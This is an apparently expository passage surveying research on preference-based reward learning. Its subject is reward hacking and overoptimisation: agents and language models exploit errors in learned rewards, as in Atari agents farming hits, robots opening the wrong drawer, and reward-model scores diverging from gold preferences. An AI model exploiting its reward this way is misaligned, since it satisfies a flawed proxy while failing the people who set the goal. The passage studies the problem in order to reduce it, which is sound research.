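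McKinney and colleagues suggest this happens because a first agent trained for eight million steps soon runs well most of the time, so nearly all the segments available for comparison show good running. The labels then mostly help distinguish good running from very good, and give little information about how to get from falling over to running at all. The first agent no longer needs that information, but a new agent needs it from the start. In the example datasets they plotted, segments from the longest training were indeed concentrated at high true rewards, while those from the shortest covered the whole range.

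They did not test this directly, for example by adding poor segments to the concentrated dataset. Tien and colleagues' results offer some independent support, since a labeller that skipped pairs of poor trajectories also led to bad policies. An experiment by McKinney and colleagues in a grid of 100 cells provides evidence against it. Training the first agent for longer did not noticeably harm its successors, even though the learned reward eventually moved further from the true one. Their paper includes learning curves for both generations of agents in HalfCheetah, but they define the failure as a low return and do not report that new agents improved before failing.

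Another experiment used a two-room task in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The first agent rarely goes outside, so the labels barely constrain the learned reward there. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many earned close to nothing. With the average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor.

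Averaging works here because the agent is drawn to the largest error, and averaging makes the largest errors smaller. Suppose a model's errors on 200 outside cells are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest will be about 2.7 points on average, but only about 1.2 if the predictions of five independent models are averaged. If staying inside looks 2 points better than a typical outside cell, some outside cell will almost always look better than staying inside under a single model, but almost never under the average of five. Averaging would not help with an error that all five models share, such as the preference for a lower signed difference in Feeding.

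McKinney and colleagues followed up a short test by Ibarz and colleagues, who froze the reward models from their most successful runs on nine Atari games and trained new agents on each for 50 million steps. In six games the results were no better than with a reward that kept changing, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they were much worse. In the published learning curves for these three games, the score collapses as the predicted reward rises. This is direct evidence of a decline during training on a fixed reward, but each curve comes from a single run.

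Ibarz and colleagues link the problem to timing. Their reward models were a good match for the game score over 1,000 steps but a worse one over 25. For instance, if a model gives a reward slightly before the agent reaches a valuable object, the agent might collect that reward repeatedly without ever picking up the object. Comparisons also convey the size of a reward poorly, because the label is the same whether a 10-point clip loses to one worth 11 points or one worth 100.

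A more recent version of the test had mostly better results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a flawed hand-written reward, learned a correction to it from simulated comparisons, and trained new agents on the corrected reward. In tasks about traffic, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring, these agents came close to the best possible return. The pandemic agents improved further with longer training, but the glucose agents got worse when they trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while learning the correction.

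In the glucose task, performance was good at first and later declined under a fixed reward. This result is an average of only three runs, in one of three tasks, and the starting point was a hand-written reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training a new agent for about as long as the agents that helped produce the reward. This is easy to do, but it isn't guaranteed to work if the new agent learns faster or has a different design.

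### Labels from people

Simulated labels make these experiments practical. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues use in their estimates, a person would need about 70 hours to produce 52,326 comparisons. But labels generated from the true reward do not show whether people would make the same choices, or whether they want what the true reward measures. Adding random mistakes does not solve this problem, because people's errors often have a pattern.

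Ibarz and colleagues saw such patterns when they hired people to label Atari clips. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and collect an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers penalised dying, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. They also made outright mistakes in 5% to 10% of labels, but simulated mistakes at that rate did little harm in most games. Because these labels came from the full training loop, the results show how human labellers add to the problem but don't test the effect with a fixed reward.

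Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, supply that test, although with a planner instead of an agent that learns. At every step, their simulated robot considers 256 possible plans, each 20 actions long. The plans are random variations on the behaviour of a policy that imitates the labelled data. A fixed reward model scores each plan, and the robot carries out the first action of a weighted average, with

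weight of a plan ∝ exp(learned return / λ).

A lower λ makes the planner search harder by putting more weight on the highest-scoring plans. The planner can simulate the consequences of its actions exactly, so when it does worse than it would with the true reward, the cause is the reward model.

Their mathematics implies that if the robot draws one plan according to these weights, its expected true return rises with harder search while the true and learned returns are positively correlated under the current weights, and falls once the correlation becomes negative. Suppose three plans have learned returns of 0, 1 and 2 and true returns of 0, 3 and 1. With equal weights, the average true return is 1.33. As search gets harder, the average peaks at 1.43 when λ is about 1.7, then falls to 1 as λ approaches 0 and the third plan takes all the weight. The initial gain occurs because the learned reward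 correctly ranks the first plan lowest. After that, the choice is mainly between the other two plans, which the learned reward ranks in the wrong order.

On HalfCheetah, Bakshi and Bose used 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers, who agreed with the true ranking 73% of the time. The imitating policy alone had a true return of 412. Gentle search with the learned reward raised it to 480, and hard search lowered it to 262. Hard search with the true reward reached 980. With the learned reward, the return therefore rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger, though across separate settings and not during one training run. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the return fell from 468 with gentle search to 356 with hard search. It also fell with the true reward, because the planner looks too few steps ahead to predict that the robot will topple, so the learned reward explains only part of the drop.

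The two researchers also labelled pairs themselves without knowing the true scores. When one of them expressed a preference, it matched the true ranking about 97% of the time. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, the imitating policy succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs. With a reward learned from 300 of these labels, the gentlest search succeeded in 20 out of 20. Harder search left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, and it did no better with 500 labels.

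With 500 simulated labels, hard search left the drawer shut in only 9 of 20 runs, so the same number of human labels gave worse results on this task. In a second task, where the arm slides a plate, human labels were less open to exploitation than simulated ones. Increasing the number of simulated labels to 2,000 made hard search safe for the drawer, but for the plate it lowered the true return to 319, from 436 with 500 labels. Averaging several reward models, which had solved McKinney and colleagues' two-room task, helped in some of these tasks but not in others.

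### When success hides a growing failure

A fixed reward can also make an agent better at its task while making it more prone to a particular mistake. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested this with ready-made reward models that score a robot from camera images and an instruction. They did not train these models on their own comparisons, so the experiment is about learned rewards more broadly.

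The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training on the learned reward, it did so in 17.2% of simulated trials and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training on rewards from a model called Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of success raised successes by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. The trained policies behaved similarly on a physical robot, where Robometer training raised successes from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

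The usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. Given one successful and one failed run, Robometer scored the successful run higher about 85% of the time. When the failed run involved the wrong drawer, this dropped to 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure is high because most failed runs accomplish almost nothing and are easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 1 and everything else scores 0. With the starting rates above and a β of 1, successes rise to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 25%. As the penalty weakens further, the rates approach 55% and 45%. The success rate never falls, so someone watching only that curve would see no reason to stop.

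If wrong-drawer failures scored slightly higher, at 1.2 instead of 1, the familiar decline would appear. The success rate would rise from 17% to 29% at a β of 1, then fall to 14% at a β of 0.1. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the growth of a hidden failure and the eventual fall in performance as parts of one range of outcomes.

The researchers tested the explanation on a second task, in which a robot had to stack a particular cube but could pick up a decoy instead. They used the scores of untrained runs to predict which of three arrangements would make this mistake more common. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not increase it in the other two.

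## Experiments that update the reward while the agent explores

When Luo and colleagues' robot opened the wrong drawer, nobody compared that behaviour with the right one, so the reward did not change. In the full training loop, people would see the new behaviour in the next round of comparisons, and the reward model would train on their answers. This can correct a misleading reward, but in some experiments the agent got worse after a new round of comparisons.

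### Labels at the start or throughout training

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared two versions of their system, one in which a program labelled segments throughout training and one in which it labelled them only at the beginning, when the agent still acted at random. The agents that relied on early labels performed poorly. The researchers used 700 labels for each simulated robot task, averaging scores over five runs, and roughly 5,000 for each Atari game, averaging over three.

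Their explanation is that an agent visits different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. The endless volleys in Pong fit this account. A player that moves at random loses nearly every point, so the early clips presumably differed mainly in whether the agent lost a point. An agent can do very well on a reward learned from such clips by returning every ball.

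Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback during training prevents the system from "exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward function". Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because it compared continual labelling with labels from random play, which is about the poorest coverage anyone would choose. When Ibarz and colleagues later froze rewards from successful runs, new agents in three games exploited them. Labelling during training had kept the first agents away from errors in the learned rewards without removing those errors. The Pong result also shows how the agent ended up playing, but not that it had played better earlier.

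The agent needs a decent reward from the start but also needs new labels when it reaches new situations, so the researchers collected labels quickly at first and more slowly as training went on. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained agent. Each Atari run began with 500 comparisons, and the labelling rate then fell to half its initial value after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. The researchers also gave the agent a bonus for acting randomly, because an agent that has settled into a routine explores too little when the reward changes.

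### When more comparisons made the agent worse

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used four simulated tasks in which a plausible hand-written reward leads to bad behaviour. They wanted to know whether comparisons could repair these rewards, and whether repair needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

| Task | Behaviour under the hand-written reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
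|---|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates real government strategies | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Merging a fleet of cars onto a highway | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
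| Watering nine tomatoes on a grid | Stays at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered | Waters three of the tomatoes | 361 |

A program chose between whole runs, or thirds of a run in the insulin task, with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the true reward. After each round, the researchers fitted a new reward network to all the choices so far and trained a policy on it. They averaged the main results over three runs of the whole procedure and later repeated the comparison using nine runs, mostly with fewer rounds.

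The standard method learned its reward from scratch. It trained five reward models and collected labels for the pairs on which the models disagreed most. To give it a fair chance, the researchers let it use runs of the reference policy as well as the agent's own. Its performance still rose and fell as comparisons accumulated.

The horizontal axis of this graph is the number of labelled comparisons, so here the agent did get worse after receiving extra labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the resulting policy, much as a tiny change in the reward for pushing sent the cleaning robot to a different corner of the square. Some of the swings may also be due to chance, because each round trains a new reward network from random weights, and two networks fitted to the same labels could lead to different policies.

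After five rounds of the tomato task, or about 1,800 comparisons, the agent went to one tomato and stayed there. In the labelled pairs, the run that visited more tomatoes was always the better one. The reward model therefore gave points whenever the agent entered a tile with a tomato, while the true reward counts only the first visit.

Suppose one run visits three tomatoes once each, and another visits a single tomato once. The runs score 3 and 1 under both "a point per tomato watered" and "a point per step on a tomato tile", so comparisons like this can't distinguish the two rules. But a run that spends 50 steps on the same tile scores 1 under the first rule and 50 under the second.

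The next round can correct the mistake. If the program compares those 50 steps on one tile with a run that waters three tomatoes, it will probably prefer the second run. The learned reward totals 50 for the first run and 3 for the second, so that label adds 47 to the loss, and the next fit has to change the reward. This would explain why performance recovered in later rounds after each fall.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues classify the failure as a confusion of means and ends. But poor coverage is enough to explain it, because the program added up true rewards and gave no credit for promising positions.

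An engineer who could see the true return could pick the best round. Without it, the methods that oscillate are impractical even if they eventually reach a good policy, because the engineer can't tell whether the latest round made the policy better or worse.

### Repairing a reward instead of learning one

The repair method keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, it compares every run of the current agent with every run of the reference policy, so the 6,241 comparisons in the pandemic task involve only 79 runs of each.

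The loss has three parts:

loss = usual comparison loss for the corrected reward

+ λ × average of [correction(A)² + correction(B)²], over pairs that the hand-written reward ranks correctly

+ λ × average of correction(preferred run)², over pairs that it ranks wrongly.

Here correction(A) is the total correction along run A. The second part discourages changes where the hand-written reward already agrees with the labels. The third part penalizes raising the reward of the preferred run more than lowering the reward of the rejected one. The weight λ is 10 divided by the number of pairs that the hand-written reward ranks correctly, so both penalties weaken as labels accumulate.

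Lowering and raising would fix the ranking equally well, but they have different effects on what the agent tries next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show this with a single choice between actions. With invented numbers, their example looks like this:

| Action | Hand-written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B (reference policy) | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 9 |

The agent takes A, and the labeller prefers B. If fitting the reward to this comparison lowers A's reward below 1, the agent next takes D, so the method finds the best action after one comparison. If it raises B's reward above 10 instead, the agent copies the reference policy and never tries D. Picking pairs at random would take two comparisons on average before A came up, or 50 with a hundred actions.

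The method can also stop correcting the reward too soon. If the true reward for C were 10, the agent would still move from A to D. The labeller would prefer D to B, as the hand-written reward predicts, so the method would make no further correction and the agent would never try C.

The theory allows for such cases. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noise-free labels that always favour the run with the lower total regret, and comparisons that cover every run either policy can produce. Even then, the final policy can still be poor if the reference policy is poor.

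In the experiments, the method did considerably better than its guarantee. After two rounds, it beat every alternative in three tasks and matched the standard method in the traffic task. Two rounds required 722 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 3,042 in the insulin task and 12,482 in the pandemic task. By the end, it matched or beat the alternatives in every task and outperformed the reference policy. In the repeat with nine runs, its lead over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round of each task except traffic.

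One alternative used no labels and trained on the hand-written reward with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Others combined such a penalty with a reward or correction learned from comparisons. The most similar alternative, residual reward modelling, also learned a correction, but used the standard loss and chose comparisons by uncertainty. Both the new loss and the choice of comparisons affected the results. With the standard loss, the repair method gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did. In the tomato task, the agent then watered the same three tomatoes and didn't explore the rest of the grid.

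Replacing the reference policy with one that had random weights made little difference, because the reference policy serves as a contrast to the agent's behaviour, and a policy that behaves badly can also provide one. Using half of each round to compare the agent's runs with one another slowed learning or made it less stable in three tasks, though it eventually helped in the pandemic task.

The hand-written reward, by contrast, had to contain some useful information. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task. The method still worked when the hand-written reward undervalued good behaviour, the opposite of the error the method's loss targets, but it needed more comparisons in the tomato task. In that task, labels slightly noisier than usual did not lower performance, but halving the influence of the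 true reward on the labeller's choices did.

The insulin task shows a limit to what repeated rounds can correct. In each round, the policy trained for about 1.5 million steps, so the labels covered only behaviour that an agent reaches in that time. This may be why new agents eventually got worse when they trained on the finished reward for much longer. More rounds of the same length might not have prevented this, because the labeller still would not have seen what an agent does after several million steps.

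### Which behaviour to ask about

A labeller can compare only a small fraction of what an agent does, so some methods choose pairs of behaviours on which several reward models disagree. Christiano and colleagues, and Ibarz and colleagues, found that this often helps no more than choosing pairs at random. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the usual methods select the wrong behaviour for labellers to compare.

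Researchers had an agent move across a square to a goal and recorded where the labelled segments came from. The agent used PEBBLE, a popular algorithm that stores past experience and picks segments from it to be compared. Whether it chose segments at random or by disagreement, most came from places the current policy no longer visited. Labels on these segments may make the reward model more accurate overall, but they have little effect on what the agent learns next.

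To fix this, Hu and colleagues choose segments only from the most recent runs, which takes little more than shrinking the store. They also train the agent more often on recent experience. These changes improved performance in the navigation task and in standard tests with simulated robots. In the walking and running tasks, performance fell when they took 20% or 50% of the segments from the full store.

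In the navigation task, the learned reward could be more useful than the true one despite differing from it. It discouraged detours more strongly, so the agent learned the direct route faster. Accuracy over the whole square was therefore a poor predictor of how well the reward would train this agent. But a reward that is reliable only along one agent's path may mislead the next agent. McKinney and colleagues' new HalfCheetah agents failed when trained on rewards that had worked well for earlier agents.

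Even the agent's most recent behaviour may not be enough to train its reward model, because the next update may lead the agent to behave in new ways. In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models judged trajectories reliably when these resembled the labelled ones, but became unreliable on trajectories that the agent produced by exploring. Errors on trajectories close to the current policy did the most direct damage because they misdirected the next update.

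In the corridor, a robot that has just learned to park on tile 6 will soon find out how much reward tile 7 gives. If the learned reward is wrong there, the next update can move the robot past the dock. An error on tile 10 may not matter until the robot has begun to move toward that tile.

Proximal policy exploration encourages the agent to explore rarely sampled regions near its current behaviour. It then selects a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories for comparison. The unfamiliar ones extend the reward model's coverage, and the familiar ones help preserve its existing accuracy. In simulated control tasks, agents trained this way used labels and training steps more efficiently than agents trained with existing methods.

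An earlier version of the work, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also reports that better accuracy near the policy made training more reliable and more varied feedback reduced the number of labels needed. This need not conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that segments from the full store lowered performance, because that store mostly holds behaviour the agent has abandoned, while proximal policy exploration targets behaviour the agent may be about to adopt.

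Zhu, Liu and colleagues measured misgeneralisation by checking the reward model on trajectories unlike its training data. Their results support the claim that such errors can send an update in the wrong direction. They do not establish how often a series of bad updates makes an agent that did well early on get worse and stay worse, since a misdirected update can also only slow the agent down.

### Sending the agent to look for errors

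Other methods change where the agent goes so that people have more informative behaviour to compare. In 2022, Liang and colleagues proposed adding a bonus to the learned reward wherever the estimate of that reward is uncertain. In the corridor, this would draw the robot towards tile 7 as long as the reward models gave different estimates for it. If they had all learned to base the reward on the tile number, their estimates would match and there would be no bonus.

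Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added this bonus to the standard method, along with an initial phase in which the agent tried to visit as many different states as possible. They faded the bonus out in the second half of the comparisons. After one round, the combination matched the repair method in the traffic task but started out worse in the other three.

They suspect that seeking uncertainty works badly where most states are bad. There are many ways to give a patient too much or too little insulin, for example, and the reward model may be uncertain about all of them. Comparing two such failures gives little information about good treatment. This test measured only performance, so it does not show whether the bonus made the reward more accurate in the places the agent explored.

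*SENIOR* (2025) uses a different bonus, which is highest in states that people favour and the agent has rarely visited. It estimates how common each state is in the preference data and in the agent's recent experience, and computes

score = density in the preference data / density in the agent's experience.

If a state accounts for 10% of the first and 1% of the second, its score is 10. If it accounts for 10% and 20%, the score is 0.5. The method rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and gives the bonus exponentially less weight as training continues.

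A state missing from the preference data has a density close to zero in that data, so its score is also close to zero. If no comparison includes tile 7, this bonus will steer the robot back towards tiles people have already judged. That could help it reach the dock sooner, but it would not help the owner discover that the reward is wrong further on. The agent would have to find the error by following the learned reward.

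*PB²* (2025) trains several policies at once. They begin by seeking out rare states, with a reward of −log p for reaching a state of probability p. One policy, called the anchor, then maximises the learned reward, while the others explore different behaviour, guided by a network that learns to tell the policies apart. The labeller compares segments from recent runs of all the policies. If the anchor drives past the dock, another policy may still park there, which gives the owner a useful comparison without anyone supplying a reference policy. The drawback is having to train several agents instead of one.

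*UBP2* learns a model of how the environment works, so it can plan ahead by simulating the results of its actions. It also asks for comparisons of segments with a high predicted reward that the reward models are uncertain about. Favoring high predicted rewards makes sense because an overestimate does most harm where it makes a state look better than the right one. In the corridor, *UBP2* would prioritize a segment on tile 9 over an equally uncertain segment with a low predicted reward. As with the 2022 method, this relies on the reward models disagreeing about tile 9.

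In most of its tests, *UBP2* succeeded earlier than comparable methods that did not seek out uncertainty. An agent may succeed sooner because its comparisons removed errors from the reward, or because it found a good policy before it encountered any errors, and a curve of task performance does not show which happened. Finding out would require testing the reward on unfamiliar behaviour, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues did, or freezing the reward and training a new agent with it.

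### Whether the loop corrects itself

The argument for self-correction is that an agent looks for high rewards, so it has a reason to go wherever the learned reward is too high. The next round of comparisons can then lower that reward. The errors that most attract the agent are therefore the ones people see first, so nobody has to label every possible behaviour in advance.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves for text models that if each batch of comparisons is large enough, every update improves coverage and makes the next batch more informative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in small environments, the total regret of a variant of their repair method grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Total regret after a hundred rounds would then be about ten times that after one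 round, and the average regret per round would shrink towards zero. This variant deliberately explores policies that might still be optimal, and the proof requires the return to be a weighted sum of known features. The researchers didn't explore this way in the four main tasks, where it would have been intractable.

A shrinking average loss doesn't undo an early mistake that causes permanent harm. In the insulin simulator, a patient can die, and nothing happens for the rest of the run. The program that labels the runs can still use that run in a comparison that helps correct the reward, but with a real patient the correction would come too late. Training in a simulator avoids this harm, but the simulator must be accurate enough for the corrected reward to carry over to real patients.

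Training itself can also go wrong in ways that can't be undone. Christiano and colleagues trained the Atari reward model on the first labels for 200 passes before the agent began to learn, to make it less likely that the agent would "irreversibly" learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model. Once an agent has settled on one behaviour, it keeps producing similar recordings, so the labeller has few differences to judge.

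The argument also works only for rewards that are too high. Suppose that after some corrections, the learned reward is 5 on tile 5 but only 4 on tile 6, where the dock is, so the robot stops at tile 5. All its new segments come from tiles 0 to 5, which the learned reward ranks correctly, so the new labels are all consistent with it. The owner would see the mistake when comparing tiles 5 and 6, but can't compare them until the robot visits tile 6. A little random movement would solve the problem in a corridor, but not in a task where the missing behaviour takes a long sequence of correct actions.

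Residual reward modelling got stuck in a similar way in the tomato task. The hand-written reward first sent the agent to the sprinkler, and three tomatoes lay on the route. Runs that watered more of these three were ranked above runs that watered fewer, so the correction raised the rewards along the route. The agent then had less reason to go to the other side of the grid, and the following rounds contained more runs along the same route. The labels ranked the runs correctly each time, but performance did not improve after many comparisons. The repair method escaped this problem because its reference policy supplied runs from elsewhere.

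Labels may also arrive too late to steer the agent. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) describes continual querying as infeasible in practice, because developers usually collect preferences in fixed batches, fit a reward model and then train on it. Between batches, the agent trains on an unchanging reward, as in the fixed-reward experiments. Continual labelling also depends on people being available. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, one contractor departed from the usual schedule, and the one-legged robot's progress became irregular. They also suspected that uneven labelling had concentrated the comparisons in a narrow range of situations.

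Late labels do less damage if the agent changes slowly or waits for them. Hu and colleagues' method at least ensures that labels concern the agent's current behavior when they arrive.

An error may come back after people have corrected it. Christiano and colleagues' Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight. In a run with 5,500 labels, it was no longer training on the first 2,500 by the end. If some of those were the only evidence against a behaviour, the model could overrate it again.

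Keeping all the labels prevents this kind of forgetting, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues still observed oscillations when they refitted the standard method's reward to every label in each round. A new fit can satisfy all the old comparisons and still be wrong about states that none of them covers. If twenty unexplored states each have a higher predicted reward than the right one, and each round corrects only one of these errors, the agent will go to the wrong state twenty times before it returns to the right one. A reward model may correct several errors at once if it generalises well, or introduce new ones if it generalises badly.

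## Evidence from language models

Most of the robots and game-playing agents in these experiments began by acting at random. A language model can already write sensible answers when it starts training on a learned reward, and each of its actions is a whole answer.

A language model explores by sampling answers it would rarely give. If a sampled answer earns more reward than expected, training makes it and similar answers more likely. Rare answers become common, and answers the model would almost never have given begin to appear. A model that is already competent when this training starts is less likely to get stuck the way the Montezuma's Revenge agents did, but it also has more abilities that the training could damage.

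Even a small change of wording can mislead a reward model. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model correctly ranked "August 2, 1776" above "July 4, 1776" as the date when delegates signed the Declaration of Independence. The ranking flipped when the researchers added a warning to the first answer that it might be misleading and a note to the second that it was helpful and safe.

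### Distance from the starting model

Researchers usually measure how far training has moved a language model by the KL divergence from the starting model, the same quantity that KL penalties use:

KL = average, over the trained model's answers, of log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model).

The KL is 0 if training has changed nothing. If the trained model always gives one particular answer, and the starting model gave it once in a thousand samples, the KL is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

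In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and varied the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers compared each model's summaries with reference summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse in the labellers' judgement. The labellers' ratings fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. Each result comes from a separate model trained with its own penalty, so the decline did not happen within one training run.

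The test used an early version of the reward model, and the finished system worked well. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate examples. But even the later reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, while a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

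### A large model in place of people

Human judgements are too expensive for mapping such curves in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model's scores determined which answer was labelled as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and used the gold model to score the results.

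They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers from it and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Here is what best-of-n picked for the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| Answers sampled | Subject of the chosen answer | Learned reward | Gold score |
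|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score jumps around on a single question. Averaged over many questions, it rises smoothly and then falls. With d as the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to the average gain in gold score:

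best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and this β has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty. The gain from best-of-n stops rising where its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero. That puts the peak at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper calls α/2β the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

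If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. It falls back to zero at d = 10, and beyond that the answers are worse than the starting model's. These values make the arithmetic easy but are unrealistic for best-of-n, where the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. A d of 5 means a KL of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples per question. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 samples, a KL of about 10. If β were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, after about 150 samples.

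The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it accurately predicted the results for 60,000.

The constants α and β mean something different in the formula for reinforcement learning, where the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak would be at about d = 8,100. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at d = 2.7 and falls to zero at d = 7.4. The formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried fitted or extrapolated less well, or needed another constant.

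Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the learned reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. So a KL divergence that is safe for one method may be too large for another.

### Noise and misgeneralisation

Some kinds of random error in a reward model make optimisation less effective but can't make the gold score fall as the learned reward rises. Suppose the learned reward is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers with a learned reward 2 points above the mean will then average 1 point above the mean gold score, and those with a learned reward 4 points above the mean will average 2 points above the mean gold score.

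Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in this experiment to answers unlike those in the comparisons, though random errors with a different distribution could also contribute. If longer answers are always better in the data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, which is the same mistake the corridor robot made. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model kept apologising, and training collapsed. The geometric account, in which training runs into a boundary and turns, could also explain a peak, and curves of average scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

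Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller model's. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

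The experiment shows the whole rise and fall, including within reinforcement learning runs. Its weakness is that the gold model is a reward model, not a person. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. It also belongs to the same family as the models trained on its labels, and related models may share errors that people don't make. Because the gold labels define what counts as good, the experiment also excludes every case in which people misjudge an answer.

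### How much optimisation the labels support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

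They treat the true reward of every possible answer as a random draw from a normal distribution. The best of m draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average when m is large. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, the labels can't help anyone find an answer better than the best of those. Separately, a model that stays within a KL of K can't gain more than √(2K) standard deviations. Whichever limit is lower applies:

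gain ≤ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt.

If p is 1%, for example, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 4.2, so using 500 times as many labels less than doubles the limit. The limit stops rising at a KL of 2.6 with the smaller dataset and 8.7 with the larger one. The formula therefore implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But calculating the budget requires a value for p, which is a simplification that developers can't look up.

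Under this law, the gain levels off once K exceeds the part that depends on M, and it never falls as K grows. The proof that a gain of this order is achievable uses an ideal reward model, which assigns each answer its average true reward given all the labels. Optimising this reward harder can't lower the true reward on average. A decline therefore has to come from something the formula leaves out, such as a reward model that is confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers.

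Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and with learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score on each curve. The peaks closely followed the square root of log M, with R² between 0.947 and 0.992 across ten settings. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about equally well.

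Finding the peak requires the gold scores, which a developer would not have. The fits also use only the peaks, so they leave out how quickly performance falls afterward. No people supplied labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model on the reward.

### Repeating the labelling

New comparisons should let a model move further from its starting point before it loses its gains. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score is higher by β × d × log k. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the gain from a single round has fallen to zero by d = 7.4. Over the same distance, two rounds would raise the score by 2.6 and four by 5.1, so each additional round adds less than the one before.

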